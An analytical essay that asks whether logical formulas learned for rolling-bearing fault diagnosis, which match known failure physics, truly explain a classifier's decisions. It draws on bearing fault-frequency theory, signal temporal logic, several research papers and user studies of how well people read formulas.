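# Whether learned logical formulas that match known physical failure mechanisms explain a model's decisions

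## Bearing faults, temporal logic and two meanings of explanation

Machine fault diagnosis uses measurements, most often of vibration, to determine whether a machine part is damaged and where. Many recent systems use neural networks, which can be very accurate but usually give no readable reasons for a diagnosis. A smaller group of methods learns a logical formula from recorded data, or builds a network that an engineer can read as a formula. The formula states a condition on the signal, for instance that the vibration exceeds a certain level at least once in a certain interval, and a recording that satisfies it gets the corresponding diagnosis. Researchers often say that their formulas agree with the known physics of how the part fails, and take this as a sign that the formula reveals the mechanism behind the decision. They usually test on rolling bearings, which carry a turning shaft on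 balls or rollers between two rings, the inner race and the outer race.

Chen, Liu and Chen (2020), in *Frequency-temporal-logic-based bearing fault diagnosis and fault interpretation using Bayesian optimization*, learned one formula for each of four conditions: a healthy bearing, or damage on the inner race, the outer race or a rolling element. The inner-race formula is met when the second temporal moment of the vibration rises above 0.2 at least once between 0.19 and 0.58 on a normalised frequency axis. (The printed version nests two "at least once" clauses, one running from 0.06 to 0.15 and the other from 0.13 to 0.43, and nesting adds their limits.) The second temporal moment is the average squared time at which the energy of a given frequency arrives. Chen and colleagues compute it on one of eight components into which they split the signal.

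A computer search produced this rule from 450 short stretches of vibration with inner-race damage and 450 from the other three conditions. The search used no bearing theory except whatever was built into the choice of measure. Yet Chen and colleagues judge the learned formulas to be "in line with the fault mechanism". Even if they are right, it is unclear what the agreement explains. It might show how the classifier reached its decision or why the bearing vibrates as it does, or it might only make the decision easier to accept.

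### From a pit to a vibration signal

A bearing under load eventually wears out through fatigue. Tiny cracks form beneath the surface of a race and spread upward until flakes of metal break off and leave a pit. Dirt, water, poor lubrication and careless mounting can make this happen early. After that, every ball that rolls over the pit briefly loses its load and then takes it up again with a jolt. This short, sharp impulse makes the structure ring.

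*Detecting faulty rolling-element bearings*, a technical note from the measuring-instrument maker Brüel & Kjær, compares the strike to a hammer hitting a bell. The bearing, its housing and the machine's casing together act as the bell. They ring at their own frequencies, which don't depend on how often or how hard they are struck. In machines, these frequencies generally lie between 1 and 20 kHz and spread over bands, called resonance bands, instead of forming distinct tones as in a bell. Each strike produces a burst of ringing that dies away, and then the next ball arrives.

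So the signal has two time scales in it. The ringing is fast, thousands of cycles a second, and belongs mainly to the structure. The strikes are slow, perhaps a hundred or two a second, and their rate depends on where the pit is. Bolt the same damaged bearing into a heavier housing and the resonance bands will move, while the strike rate at a given shaft speed will stay where it was. Move the pit from the inner race to the outer race of the same machine and the strike rate changes, while the bands change much less. (They can change a little in strength, because the shock from the inner race has to pass through the balls on its way out, and every joint damps it.)

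The strike rate follows from geometry. Take the common arrangement, with the outer race fixed and the inner race turning with the shaft at *f* turns a second. If the balls roll without slipping, their centres move at the average of the speeds of the two surfaces they touch. The cage, the ring that keeps the balls apart, travels with them, and therefore turns at a little under half the shaft speed:

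$$f_{cage} = \frac{f}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)$$

Here *d* is the diameter of a ball, *D* is the pitch diameter (of the circle through the centres of the balls) and α is the contact angle, at which the balls press on the races. A pit in the outer race stands still, so all *n* balls pass it once for each turn of the cage. A pit in the inner race moves with the shaft, overtakes the cage, and meets the balls at *n* times the difference between the two speeds. That gives the two formulas that engineers use, and which *Pattern Recognition of Bearing Faults using Smoother Statistical Features* (2015) sets out in the same form:

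$$f_{outer} = \frac{n f}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right) \qquad f_{inner} = \frac{n f}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)$$

A damaged ball is slightly different. It spins about its own axis, and in each turn the pit strikes the inner race once and the outer race once, so the strike rate is twice the spin rate:

$$f_{ball} = 2 \times \frac{D f}{2d}\left(1 - \left(\frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)^2\right)$$

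These are the characteristic fault frequencies. Researchers most often test their methods on recordings from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) in Ohio. CWRU's *Apparatus & Procedures* describes the rig as a 2-horsepower electric motor whose shaft runs in the test bearings. Magnets hold accelerometers to the housing, and their signals are sampled 12,000 times a second, or 48,000 in some runs. The pits are seeded faults, which the experimenters made deliberately with electrical discharges, in diameters from 0.007 to 0.040 inches. CWRU's *Bearing Data Center* gives the motor speed as 1,797 revolutions a minute at the lightest load and 1,720 at the heaviest.

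For the bearing at the drive end of the motor, *Application of Deep Learning for Predictive Maintenance of Oilfield Equipment* (2023) lists the fault frequencies as multiples of shaft speed: 5.4152 for the inner race, 3.5848 for the outer race and 4.7135 for a ball. The geometry can be worked back from these. By the formulas above, the two race multiples must add up to the number of balls, and they add up to nine. Their difference divided by nine is 0.2034, so with a contact angle of zero each ball is about a fifth as wide as the circle it runs on. Put that ratio into the formula for the ball and it returns 4.71, which agrees with the third multiple. At 1,797 revolutions a minute the shaft turns 29.95 times a second, and the multiples become:

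| Where the pit is | Multiple of shaft speed | Strikes per second | Time between strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner race | 5.4152 | 162.2 | 6.2 ms |
| Outer race | 3.5848 | 107.4 | 9.3 ms |
| Ball | 4.7135 | 141.2 | 7.1 ms |

*From Noise to Prognosis* (2026) gives the same inner-race figure, 162.179 Hz, for the same shaft speed. Its outer-race figure, about 103 Hz, is lower than the one in the table because the shaft in that recording turned only 28.83 times a second. The strike rate rises and falls with shaft speed, so locating a fault from the rate requires knowing the speed. On the CWRU motor, the inner-race rate drops from 162 to 155 strikes a second between the lightest and heaviest loads.

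Real bearings also deviate slightly from the formulas, which assume pure rolling. The direction of the load differs from ball to ball, as *Semi-Automated Bearing Diagnostics* explains, so some balls tend to run ahead of others. The cage holds them to a common average speed, but their spacing jitters and the average shifts slightly. In the CWRU recordings, *Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with a Spectrum Searching Method* (2015) found that the race frequencies seem to settle at 5.4 and 3.6 times shaft speed, less than half a per cent from the calculated values. The same paper found that recordings of ball damage often have strong components at the two race frequencies, so matching one frequency to one location works better for the races than for the balls.

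The frequency spectrum of the raw signal shows mostly resonance, because the ringing carries most of the energy. The bursts of ringing repeat at the strike rate, which engineers find with envelope analysis. They pick a resonance band, trace the outline of the bursts and look for the frequency at which the outline repeats. According to Brüel & Kjær, regular strikes then appear as a peak at the fault frequency, possibly with some of its harmonics, which distinguishes a pit from random impacts such as bubbles collapsing in a pump. A pit in the inner race turns with the shaft and passes in and out of the most heavily loaded part of the bearing, so the bursts grow and fade once per revolution. *Pattern Recognition of Bearing Faults using Smoother Statistical Features* shows the resulting sidebands, spaced at shaft speed, around the fault frequency. A pit in a fixed outer race stays in one place,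 and its position affects how strongly the machine vibrates, which is why Case Western Reserve University recorded outer-race pits at three positions around the ring.

Theory predicts that an inner-race pit in this motor will produce bursts of ringing in the structure's resonance bands. The bursts should come 6.2 milliseconds apart and grow and shrink about thirty times a second. A learned formula may match all of this pattern or only part of it. A formula that requires the 6.2-millisecond spacing matches something specific to the inner race, while nearly any impact in the machine would produce the high energy in a resonance band that another formula might require.

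### Stating a pattern in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for statements about signals that change over time. The smallest statement, a predicate, compares the signal with a number, such as "the signal is at least 0.05". Larger statements join smaller ones with "and" and "or", or put one of two temporal operators in front. "Always", written *G* for "globally", means that a statement holds at every moment of an interval. "Eventually", written *F* for "finally", means that it holds at least once in the interval. Operators can be nested, so a short formula can describe a complicated pattern.

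A signal either satisfies a formula or violates it, but STL also has a numerical measure, the robustness degree. Its sign gives the verdict, positive for satisfied and negative for violated, and its size gives the margin. Chen and colleagues set out the standard rules for computing it. For the predicate "*s* is at least *c*" the robustness at time *t* is the plain difference, *s*(*t*) − *c*. For "and" it is the smaller of the two parts' values, since a conjunction is only as safe as its weaker half, and for "or" it is the larger. The temporal operators extend this to a whole interval:

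$$\rho(G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,\,t') \qquad \rho(F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,\,t')$$

Six samples are enough to see it work. Let the predicate be "the signal is at least 0.05".

| Sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Margin over 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

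The margin for "always at least 0.05" is the minimum of the bottom row, −0.04, so the signal violates the formula. Sample 1 would have to rise by 0.04 before that could change. The margin for "eventually at least 0.05" is the maximum, +0.06, so the signal satisfies it. The two operators can also be nested, as in "eventually, the signal is at least 0.05 for two samples in a row". The margin for each pair of neighbours is its minimum, and the best pair is samples 2 and 3, so the formula holds by +0.02. The reverse nesting is the useful one for bearings. "Always, within this sample and the next two, the signal reaches 0.05" applies to every window of three samples. The worst window is the last, with +0.02, so this formula also holds.

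This last pattern, always-eventually, expresses recurrence. At 12,000 samples a second, strikes from the inner-race pit come 74 samples apart and strikes from the outer-race pit 112 apart. If each burst dies away quickly, a formula requiring the envelope to cross some threshold at least once in about every 74 samples would hold for the first and fail for the second. It would also hold for a signal that is loud all the time, so a formula for periodic strikes must also require a quiet stretch. Chen and colleagues give an example in which, whenever a component has stayed below 0.5 for 0.325 seconds, it exceeds 0.8 within the following 0.15 seconds, and the whole pattern keeps recurring. STL can therefore express the strike rate, but whether a learned formula does so depends on what the search finds.

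STL robustness is computed from minima and maxima, so a single sample can determine the result. If sample 2 in the table rises from 0.11 to 0.20, the robustness of "eventually" rises from 0.06 to 0.15, even though the other five samples are unchanged. Chen and colleagues regard this sensitivity to noise as a reason not to apply ordinary STL robustness directly to vibration. They instead apply the logic to the second temporal moment, which is smoother, and run the operators along the frequency axis, so that "eventually" means "at some frequency in this range".

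That choice matters for the inner-race rule, which includes a frequency range and a threshold but no interval between strikes. Chen and colleagues give the formula for the inner-race fault frequency alongside a motivating example with a periodically recurring pattern, but the rule their search returned has no such pattern. They say the rule agrees with the physics in that rollers strike the damaged surface and excite the resonant frequencies, but this happens with a pit in either race.

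Learning a formula of this kind means searching for the one that best separates recordings with the fault from all others. Recordings with the fault should get a positive robustness and the others a negative one, and the search maximizes the worst margin. Chen and colleagues compare this to a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that places a boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides. In their method, a neural network only guides the search by predicting which untried formulas look promising, and the resulting formula makes the diagnosis by itself. In a temporal logic network, the formula is part of the network. The network's units compute the minima and maxima, so training the network also learns the formula.

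### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Research on explainable AI distinguishes between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, including experts in the field. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) draws this distinction for systems that produce text, but the reasoning also applies to vibration data. An explanation can be readable and persuasive even though it does not match the process that produced the answer. According to Sun, such an explanation gives users unwarranted confidence and hides the cases in which the model will fail.

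An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Plausibility depends on the explanation and on what its reader already believes. A bearing specialist expects impacts and resonance, and will find an explanation that mentions them convincing whichever model it came with. Faithfulness depends on the explanation and the model, so the specialist's knowledge of bearings doesn't help in judging it. Somebody has to test the model, either by running the formula alone and checking whether the verdicts stay the same, or by altering the part of the signal that the formula refers to and checking whether the model's verdict changes.

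Learned formulas seem to have an initial advantage as explanations. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 102 articles, separates methods that explain an opaque model after training from models that are interpretable by design. Logical formulas belong to the second group, which the survey found to be more common in fault diagnosis. In the method of Chen and colleagues, the formula is itself the classifier rather than a description of a hidden model, so it is faithful by construction.

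Even so, putting the formula into words can change its meaning. Chen and colleagues interpret their inner-race rule as meaning that this fault has "larger energy" at a normalised frequency of about 0.3. But their definition of the second temporal moment divides by the total energy at each frequency, so doubling the strength of the whole signal does not change the moment. It measures when the energy arrives within the recording, not how much there is. The formula is faithful to the classifier, but the verbal interpretation, which is the part that sounds like bearing physics, is looser. An engineer who accepts that interpretation is agreeing with a claim that the classifier does not quite compute.

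This means that agreement with physics can enter during translation, after all the computing is done. The rule can still be correct and the diagnosis reliable.

### Which mechanism?

"Mechanism" has two meanings in this literature. The failure mechanism is the physical process by which a part fails and produces symptoms. In a bearing, a crack or pit forms, the balls strike it, and the housing rings. The decision mechanism is the computation that turns a model's input into a decision, such as splitting the signal, computing the moment and applying the threshold of 0.2. A claim that a formula reveals the mechanism can refer to either, and each claim needs different evidence.

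Authors easily shift between the two meanings. Hamilton and Ali (2025) keep them fairly distinct in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, a review that argues for combining neural networks with logical rules. They expect such systems to explain the decision mechanism through traceable rationales that show which rules, facts and sensor patterns led to a decision. They also expect people to check the outputs against physical laws, which makes the failure mechanism a standard to test against. Cummins and colleagues write that fault diagnosis aims to identify the cause of a fault, but then describe it as a multi-class classification problem. A classifier that outputs "inner race" gives the fault's location but doesn't explain why there is a pit there.

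Chen and colleagues make the strongest claims, writing that their formulas let technicians understand "why fault occurs" and that avoiding energy concentration, for example by adding lubrication, will lower the risk of a fault. The first claim confuses the model's decision with the bearing's failure. The faults in their data occurred because somebody cut them into the metal with an electrical discharge. The second claim reverses cause and effect. The pit causes strikes, which cause ringing, which shows up as energy in certain bands. Damping the ringing would quiet the signal but leave the pit where it is. Lubrication may well be good advice, since poor lubrication does damage bearings, but that advice comes from general knowledge of bearings, not from the formula.

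In the failure mechanism, fatigue, dirt or bad lubrication first produces a pit, and the pit then produces vibration. Seeded faults skip the first stage. Recordings of them may be very informative about how a pit in a given place makes a machine vibrate, but they contain no information about how pits form in service, and this limits any formula learned from them.

At the start of the same paper, Chen and colleagues describe a better division of labour, taken from wind turbine monitoring. The monitoring system reports in readable form that a bearing is running hot, and a bearing expert works out that the lubricant is insufficient or unsuitable. A faithful formula would serve very well as the system's report, even if it matched no theory, because the expert would know exactly what had triggered the alarm.

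The two meanings also call for different experiments. One can find out what determines the classifier's verdict by changing the signal and seeing how the verdict responds, whereas finding out what causes the vibration requires changing the bearing, speed or housing and observing the machine. Chen and colleagues based the agreement they report on a comparison of their learned formulas with what engineers already knew about bearings, not on either kind of experiment.

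## The view that the formula is the explanation

The researchers who learn these formulas think a match with bearing theory gives an engineer good reason to trust the system's diagnoses. They argue that a diagnostic system made of logical operators has no hidden reasoning behind its formula, so anyone who reads the formula can see how the system decides. They also argue that if the system learns the pattern that strikes and ringing produce, without being given information about how bearings fail, it has found the right pattern.

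The weakness of the alternatives supports this view. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with Temporal Logic Neural Network*, point out that most earlier attempts to make diagnostic networks interpretable relied on pictures, such as a map of which parts of a signal most influenced the diagnosis. To connect such a picture to a physical process, a user needs background knowledge and many numerical experiments, and the picture usually covers only one layer of the network. A formula is more definite. A statement such as "the value stays above 0.05 between these two frequencies" is either true or false of a recording, so engineers who disagree about it can check.

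### Interpretable by construction

In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the general argument that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, because their workings are readable without a second model to explain them. If a simpler model fitted to explain an opaque network agreed with it completely, the simpler model could replace the network. If it doesn't, some of its explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which.

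Rudin also disputed the belief that readable models have to be less accurate. Where the features in the data already mean something, as a person's age does, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. But a single sample of raw vibration means almost nothing to an engineer, so the bearing methods first transform the signal, and a formula is only as readable as the quantities in it. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, describe an interpretable model in Rudin's sense as one whose design rests on expert understanding of the field, and logical operators don't supply that understanding by themselves.

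In 2025 Hamilton and Ali restated the case for explicit rules in industrial maintenance. They argue that such rules can serve as tests, because a violation of an expert's rule shows either a bug or a disagreement between the data and the expert. Engineers can also maintain rules, combine them with existing procedures and carry them from one plant to another. By 2026 even critics of explainability research accepted the preference for readable models, but added that nobody knows how to build readable versions of many modern systems, including large language models. Bearing diagnosis is a much smaller problem, and model builders have produced working readable models for it.

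### A formula found by search

The system of Chen, Liu and Chen comes closest to Rudin's ideal, because the formula their search returns is the whole classifier. They cut pits into bearings of one type and ran them on a test rig at 1,800 revolutions a minute. For each of the four conditions, they took three 68-second recordings and cut them into 600 pieces of about a third of a second. The search then scored up to 2,200 candidate formulas per condition, starting with 200 random ones and adding up to 100 batches of 20 that a neural network had picked as promising.

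Chen, Liu and Chen tested each formula on 300 further pieces. The inner-race formula misclassified 4.2% of them and the healthy-bearing formula 3.2%, while the other two made no errors. A comparison with other methods later in the paper lists error rates of 0.7% and 1.7% for the same two conditions, and they don't explain the difference. The best of three support vector machines in that comparison had an error rate of 3.7% on inner-race damage, so the readable formula's error rate is either clearly lower or slightly higher, depending on which figure is right. Either way, the formula is about as accurate as the opaque classifiers, as one would hope from Rudin's argument.

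Chen, Liu and Chen go beyond strikes and resonance to say that each kind of fault concentrates energy in its own frequency bands. They also expect the match between the formulas and physics to help experts trust the system.

A second experiment in the paper counts against this reading. Chen, Liu and Chen used recordings from another machine, whose shaft speed varied between about 10 and 28 turns a second, and the task was only to tell inner-race from outer-race damage. Before learning, they flattened the spectrum of each piece of recording so that every frequency had the same strength, which they say removes resonance effects. The formulas still told the two faults apart, with test errors from 2.0% to 5.3% depending on the settings and the amount of added noise. They can't have done this by detecting a greater share of the energy at some frequencies than at others. They more likely relied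 on timing, since the second temporal moment measures when energy arrives.

### A network made of logical operators

Gang Chen, the first author of the 2020 paper, then worked with a different group to put the formula inside the network. The temporal logic network of Chen, Lu and colleagues takes 128 numbers as input and has five layers. The first layer passes the numbers to the second, which subtracts a threshold from each to give the margin of a predicate such as "the signal is at least 0.05". Each unit in the third layer applies "always", "eventually" or a nesting of the two over an interval. A small network inside the unit sets the interval and rounds it to whole positions. The fourth layer has one "and" unit and one "or" unit, and the fifth joins their results with another "and".

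Training starts with a single unit in the third layer. If the error stays too high, the procedure adds another unit of a randomly chosen kind, and it cuts any connection to the fourth layer whose weight falls below a set value. The formula therefore grows and shrinks while the network learns.

Ordinary robustness, with its minima and maxima, is awkward for such training, because only one part of the formula affects the result at any moment. Chen, Lu and colleagues use weighted STL (wSTL) instead, in which each part of the formula carries a learned weight and the operators take averages. For an "and" of *M* parts with margins ρ and weights *w*, the result is

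$$g^{\wedge} = \begin{cases} \sqrt[M]{\prod_{i=1}^{M}(1 + w_i\rho_i)} - 1 & \text{if every } \rho_i > 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\min(w_i\rho_i,\,0) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If two parts have margins of +0.02 and +0.08 and weights of 1, the minimum is 0.02, but the average used here is √(1.02 × 1.08) − 1, or about 0.05, and changing either margin changes it. If the first margin drops to −0.03, only the failing part counts and the result is −0.015. The sign is therefore the same as in ordinary STL. Chen, Lu and colleagues give a short proof that this holds for the whole network, though they print the formulas without the weights.

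Their data again came from bearings with seeded faults at a fixed shaft speed. They took 220 stretches of 1,024 samples for each of the four conditions. They split each stretch into four frequency components, computed the second temporal moment of each, joined the four results end to end and thinned them to 128 numbers. They trained the network to learn the inner-race formula on 110 stretches with inner-race damage and 90 from the other conditions, then tested it on the same numbers of new ones. They did the same for the other conditions. In the table, "shifted" means that the condition must hold for at least one position of the window as it slides up by 0 to 5 places.

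| Condition | Learned formula, over positions in the 128 numbers | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Inner race | At least 0.05 throughout 58–66 (shifted), and below 0.3 throughout 14–31, and below 0.04 throughout 45–52 | 0% |
| Outer race | Below 0.1 at least once in 60–68, and at least 0.08 at least once in 44–50, and below 0.3 throughout 18–30 (shifted) | 4.5% |
| Rolling element | Below 0.1 throughout 20–25 (shifted), and at least 0.3 throughout 65–72 | 4.5% |
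| Healthy | At least 0.4 throughout 15–25 (shifted), or at least 0.12 throughout 0–5 | 0% |

The errors are averages over ten runs. Chen, Lu and colleagues report identical training error, test error, training robustness and test robustness for the outer race and the rolling element. Formulas for two different faults would hardly match on all four figures, so a copying mistake seems likely. In a separate experiment in the paper, the rolling-element network made no errors after 40 minutes of training.

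Chen, Lu and colleagues make a stronger claim about physics than the one in the 2020 paper. They read the formulas as a sequence of impulse energies. Since the energy in a damaged bearing comes from rollers striking the fault and making the system respond, they conclude that their formula "reveals the same knowledge of the fault mechanism".

The inner-race formula gives this view only modest support. One of its three conditions requires high values and the other two forbid them. The positions run along a frequency axis, as the paper notes, so the formula doesn't describe a sequence in time. An engineer can easily read the condition that requires high values but may be unable to tell which vibration it refers to. If the four components share the 128 positions equally, with 32 each, the second component ends at position 63. The condition's window, 58–66, crosses that boundary, and still does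 after any permitted shift. It therefore covers the end of one component and the beginning of the next, which need not be a single band of frequencies in the machine.

### Events in time and failure propagation graphs

Tian, Cui and Chen (2024), in *A Neural-Symbolic Network for Interpretable Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings*, applied the logic to the time axis again, so that formulas could express the order of events. Gang Chen is again the third author, so the three studies belong to one research programme and are not independent confirmations. Their network has three parts. The first runs sixteen filters over the vibration signal and compares each filter's output with a learned threshold. The filters are Laplace wavelets, which are bursts of oscillation that die away, so the design includes a pattern resembling the ringing after an impact before training starts. The second part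 estimates which moments in the signal matter and merges them into intervals. The third builds formulas with "and", "or" and "until", using "until" to state that one event follows another within a set time. A final classifier turns the values of the formulas into a diagnosis.

Tian and colleagues first trained the network on recordings from Case Western Reserve University at the lightest load. They cut the recordings into windows of 1,024 samples, or 85 milliseconds, long enough for about fourteen strikes from an inner-race pit. The network classified 97.73% of the test data correctly across ten classes: a healthy bearing and three sizes of pit in each of three places. But they print only four formulas, one for the healthy bearing and one for each place.

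The inner-race formula describes two events. In the first, the output of filter 3 reaches 0.1289 at least once between 7.8 and 17.8 milliseconds. In the second, the output of filter 13 reaches 0.8452 at least once between 20.6 and 22.6 milliseconds. The first event has to begin within a millisecond of the start of the signal, and the second has to follow within 6.3 milliseconds. (These times are relative to one another, as nested intervals are in STL, which makes the whole harder to follow than the sentences suggest.)

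To help people who don't read logic, Tian and colleagues draw each formula as a timed failure propagation graph, a diagram that researchers at Vanderbilt University have used to analyse system failures. A dashed node stands for the fault and solid nodes for the events. Arrows show which event leads to which, and the numbers on an arrow give the time allowed. A square node requires all the events that lead into it, while a circle requires only one. The graph for the inner-race fault is a chain in which the fault leads to the first event within 1 millisecond, and that event leads to the second within 6.3 milliseconds. The graph for the outer-race fault has two such chains side by side. They put a plot of the filter's output next to each event, with a box around the stretch where the event occurs.

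The graphs are easy to follow, but the term "failure propagation" can be misleading. The arrows connect peaks within 85 milliseconds of vibration, during which the pit hardly changes, so they don't show damage spreading through a machine.

The timing is even easier to mistake for something the network learned. Tian and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that they fixed the time allowed between the two events at 6.3 milliseconds in advance, to limit the number of parameters. Strikes from an inner-race pit in this motor come 6.2 milliseconds apart, so a bearing specialist could easily see a match with theory. But the formulas for the outer race and the rolling element contain the same 6.3 milliseconds, although strikes there come 9.3 and 7.1 milliseconds apart.

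They don't claim that particular match. They say the network extracts the impulses that faults produce, and that the graphs and formulas together let people without special knowledge link the features in a signal to the mechanisms that generate them. They add that workers could then decide whether to replace or lubricate a part.

Their own test rig was a harder case, with pits of 0.8 millimetres, four shaft speeds and more noise. Accuracy with time signals averaged only 85.62%. One reason, they suggest, is that the peaks fall at different moments even in recordings of the same fault. This would be expected if a window can start at any point between two strikes, and it makes a formula that looks for peaks at set times less reliable. They then trained the network on power spectra up to 4,000 Hz, without the wavelet filters and without "until", and accuracy rose to 100%. But a spectrum doesn't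 show the order of events, so this more accurate version had no propagation graphs, the feature that was supposed to explain how a fault unfolds.

The inner-race formula for that rig holds if the normalised power reaches a threshold at least once in any of three bands: 0.3266 between about 16 and 78 Hz, 0.0006 between 795 and 904 Hz, or 0.0006 between 2,119 and 2,228 Hz. Tian and colleagues conclude that the network captures the signal's characteristic frequencies, by which they mean the bands where power is concentrated. Bearing engineers use nearly the same words for the strike rates that follow from geometry and shaft speed, and the paper reports no comparison between the learned bands and those rates. A reader who takes the phrase in the engineers' sense will therefore assume a link between the formula and the bearing's physics that has not been checked.

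On a third set of recordings, from the Machinery Failure Prevention Technology (MFPT) society, the network reached 98.86% in telling healthy bearings from those with inner-race or outer-race damage. The best opaque models in the paper's comparison scored about 2.3 percentage points higher on the Case Western data and 1 point higher on MFPT. Tian and colleagues think interpretability is worth the difference. Many maintenance departments would probably agree if someone on staff could interpret the result.

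### Can people read the formulas?

None of the three papers reports showing a formula to an engineer, which is normal for the field. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 253 contained terms suggesting an evaluation with people. They read those 253 and found that 128 (0.7% of the total) had carried one out. Their search covered only titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some studies, but they note that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. Some of the papers without such an evaluation argued that a model explainable by design doesn't need one.

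*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic formulas interpretable. None had tested that claim on anyone except the paper's own authors, so Siu and colleagues ran an experiment.

In the experiment, 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with this kind of formal logic, saw a game of capture the flag on a grid. An STL formula restricted how the blue team could move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win the game, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for right answers.

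Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give a third, and answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, because half of the formulas were valid.

Participants familiar with formal methods did slightly better, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants in general tended to approve formulas. They usually recognised a valid one, but when a formula allowed the blue team to lose, they missed the problem more often than they caught it. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it.

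Siu and four other researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory then tried to teach people to do better. Their study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), gave 55 participants a similar game with only two possible answers. One group only judged the formulas. Two other groups first had to draw example paths that satisfied the formula, and one of these got immediate feedback on whether their paths were correct. The idea came from classroom research, where students who work through examples tend to learn more.

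Overall accuracy was 65%, against 50% for guessing. The three groups scored 62%, 66% and 67%, and the differences were not statistically significant, although drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. The most telling result may be that, in the group without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew to satisfy a formula did not satisfy it. Some paths were off by a single step, and in others people had ignored whole parts of the formula.

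Diagnosing a bearing differs from checking a robot's plans, so these findings may not fully carry over. A maintenance engineer looking at one alarm has an easier task than the ones in either experiment, because the engineer only needs to see whether one recording meets one formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study of linear temporal logic (LTL), a related language without real-valued signals, in which students and researchers had matched single examples to formulas. Those participants did clearly better, but they all had some training in logic, and they too found it harder to spot a mismatch than a match. Chen, Lu and colleagues make the task easier still by plotting the signal with coloured boxes that it has to enter or avoid, which is probably good enough for checking a single verdict.

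Judging whether a formula agrees with the physics of failure is a different task, much closer to the one that people failed. A reviewer has to consider all the signals that would satisfy the formula and ask whether they would all come from a bearing with that kind of damage. Someone who approves the formula after thinking of one damaged bearing that fits is doing what Siu and colleagues suspect their participants did.

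### Translating formulas into sentences and graphs

Defenders of the view can reply that nobody has to read raw logic. Every operator has a fixed meaning, so a person or a program can translate any formula into plain English, as Tian and colleagues do for all of theirs.

Siu and colleagues presented each formula in symbols, as English text with each condition on its own line and nested parts indented, and as a decision tree. Participants liked the text best, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main obstacle. People found it hard to work out what a set of conditions allows when they all apply together.

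Language models have made translating formulas into English easier and more exact. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) includes a prompt for turning an STL formula into a single English sentence that keeps every time interval and neither adds nor drops conditions. A second model then scores how well the sentence agrees with the original human-written instruction. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) pairs each LTL formula with a short explanation of which part of it expresses which part of the written requirement, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines.

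A translation of a person's statement can be checked against what that person meant. A learned formula about bearing failure has no intended meaning to check against, so even a perfect restatement of it can be compared only with the reader's idea of how bearings fail. A reader who relies on that idea to make sense of the restatement can't then use the restatement to confirm the idea.

The prompt in *SCP-NL2TL* also represents predicates as placeholders that the model must copy unchanged. For bearings, most of the difficulty is in understanding these predicates. "The output of filter 13 reaches 0.8452 at least once" is a clear English sentence, but no bearing engineer knows what it means without seeing the shape of filter 13 and what it responds to. Rudin's requirement that a design should rest on expert understanding applies more to the predicates than to the operators. A predicate about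 the strength of the envelope at 162 Hz would mean something to any vibration analyst, even inside an ugly formula.

Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could use the robustness degree to pick out borderline cases and show them to a person. For the inner-race formula, these would be the recordings that only just pass, together with any from healthy bearings or other faults that come close to passing. An engineer might learn more about the rule from twenty of these recordings than from a well-written translation of the formula.

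## The view that a match with physics shows only plausibility

A sceptic can accept that a learned formula looks right to a bearing specialist and still deny that this is evidence of how the network decides. The argument comes from research on language processing, in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). People need an explanation because they don't already understand how a model reaches its decisions, so they can only compare the explanation with their own idea of how to decide. Their approval therefore measures how convincing the explanation is, and Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of any test of faithfulness.

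They would also keep the correct answers out, because a faithful explanation has to describe how a model reaches its wrong decisions too. Suppose a formula raises a false alarm about inner-race damage. An explanation that says balls are striking a pit in the race is false, because there is no pit, however well the explanation agrees with theory. The formula may still correctly show what set off the alarm.

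In fault diagnosis, plausibility has often been the goal. According to Chen, Lu and colleagues, most earlier work on interpretable networks in the field tried to win trust by making users feel that decisions fit their understanding of the physical process. Jacovi and Goldberg think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it.

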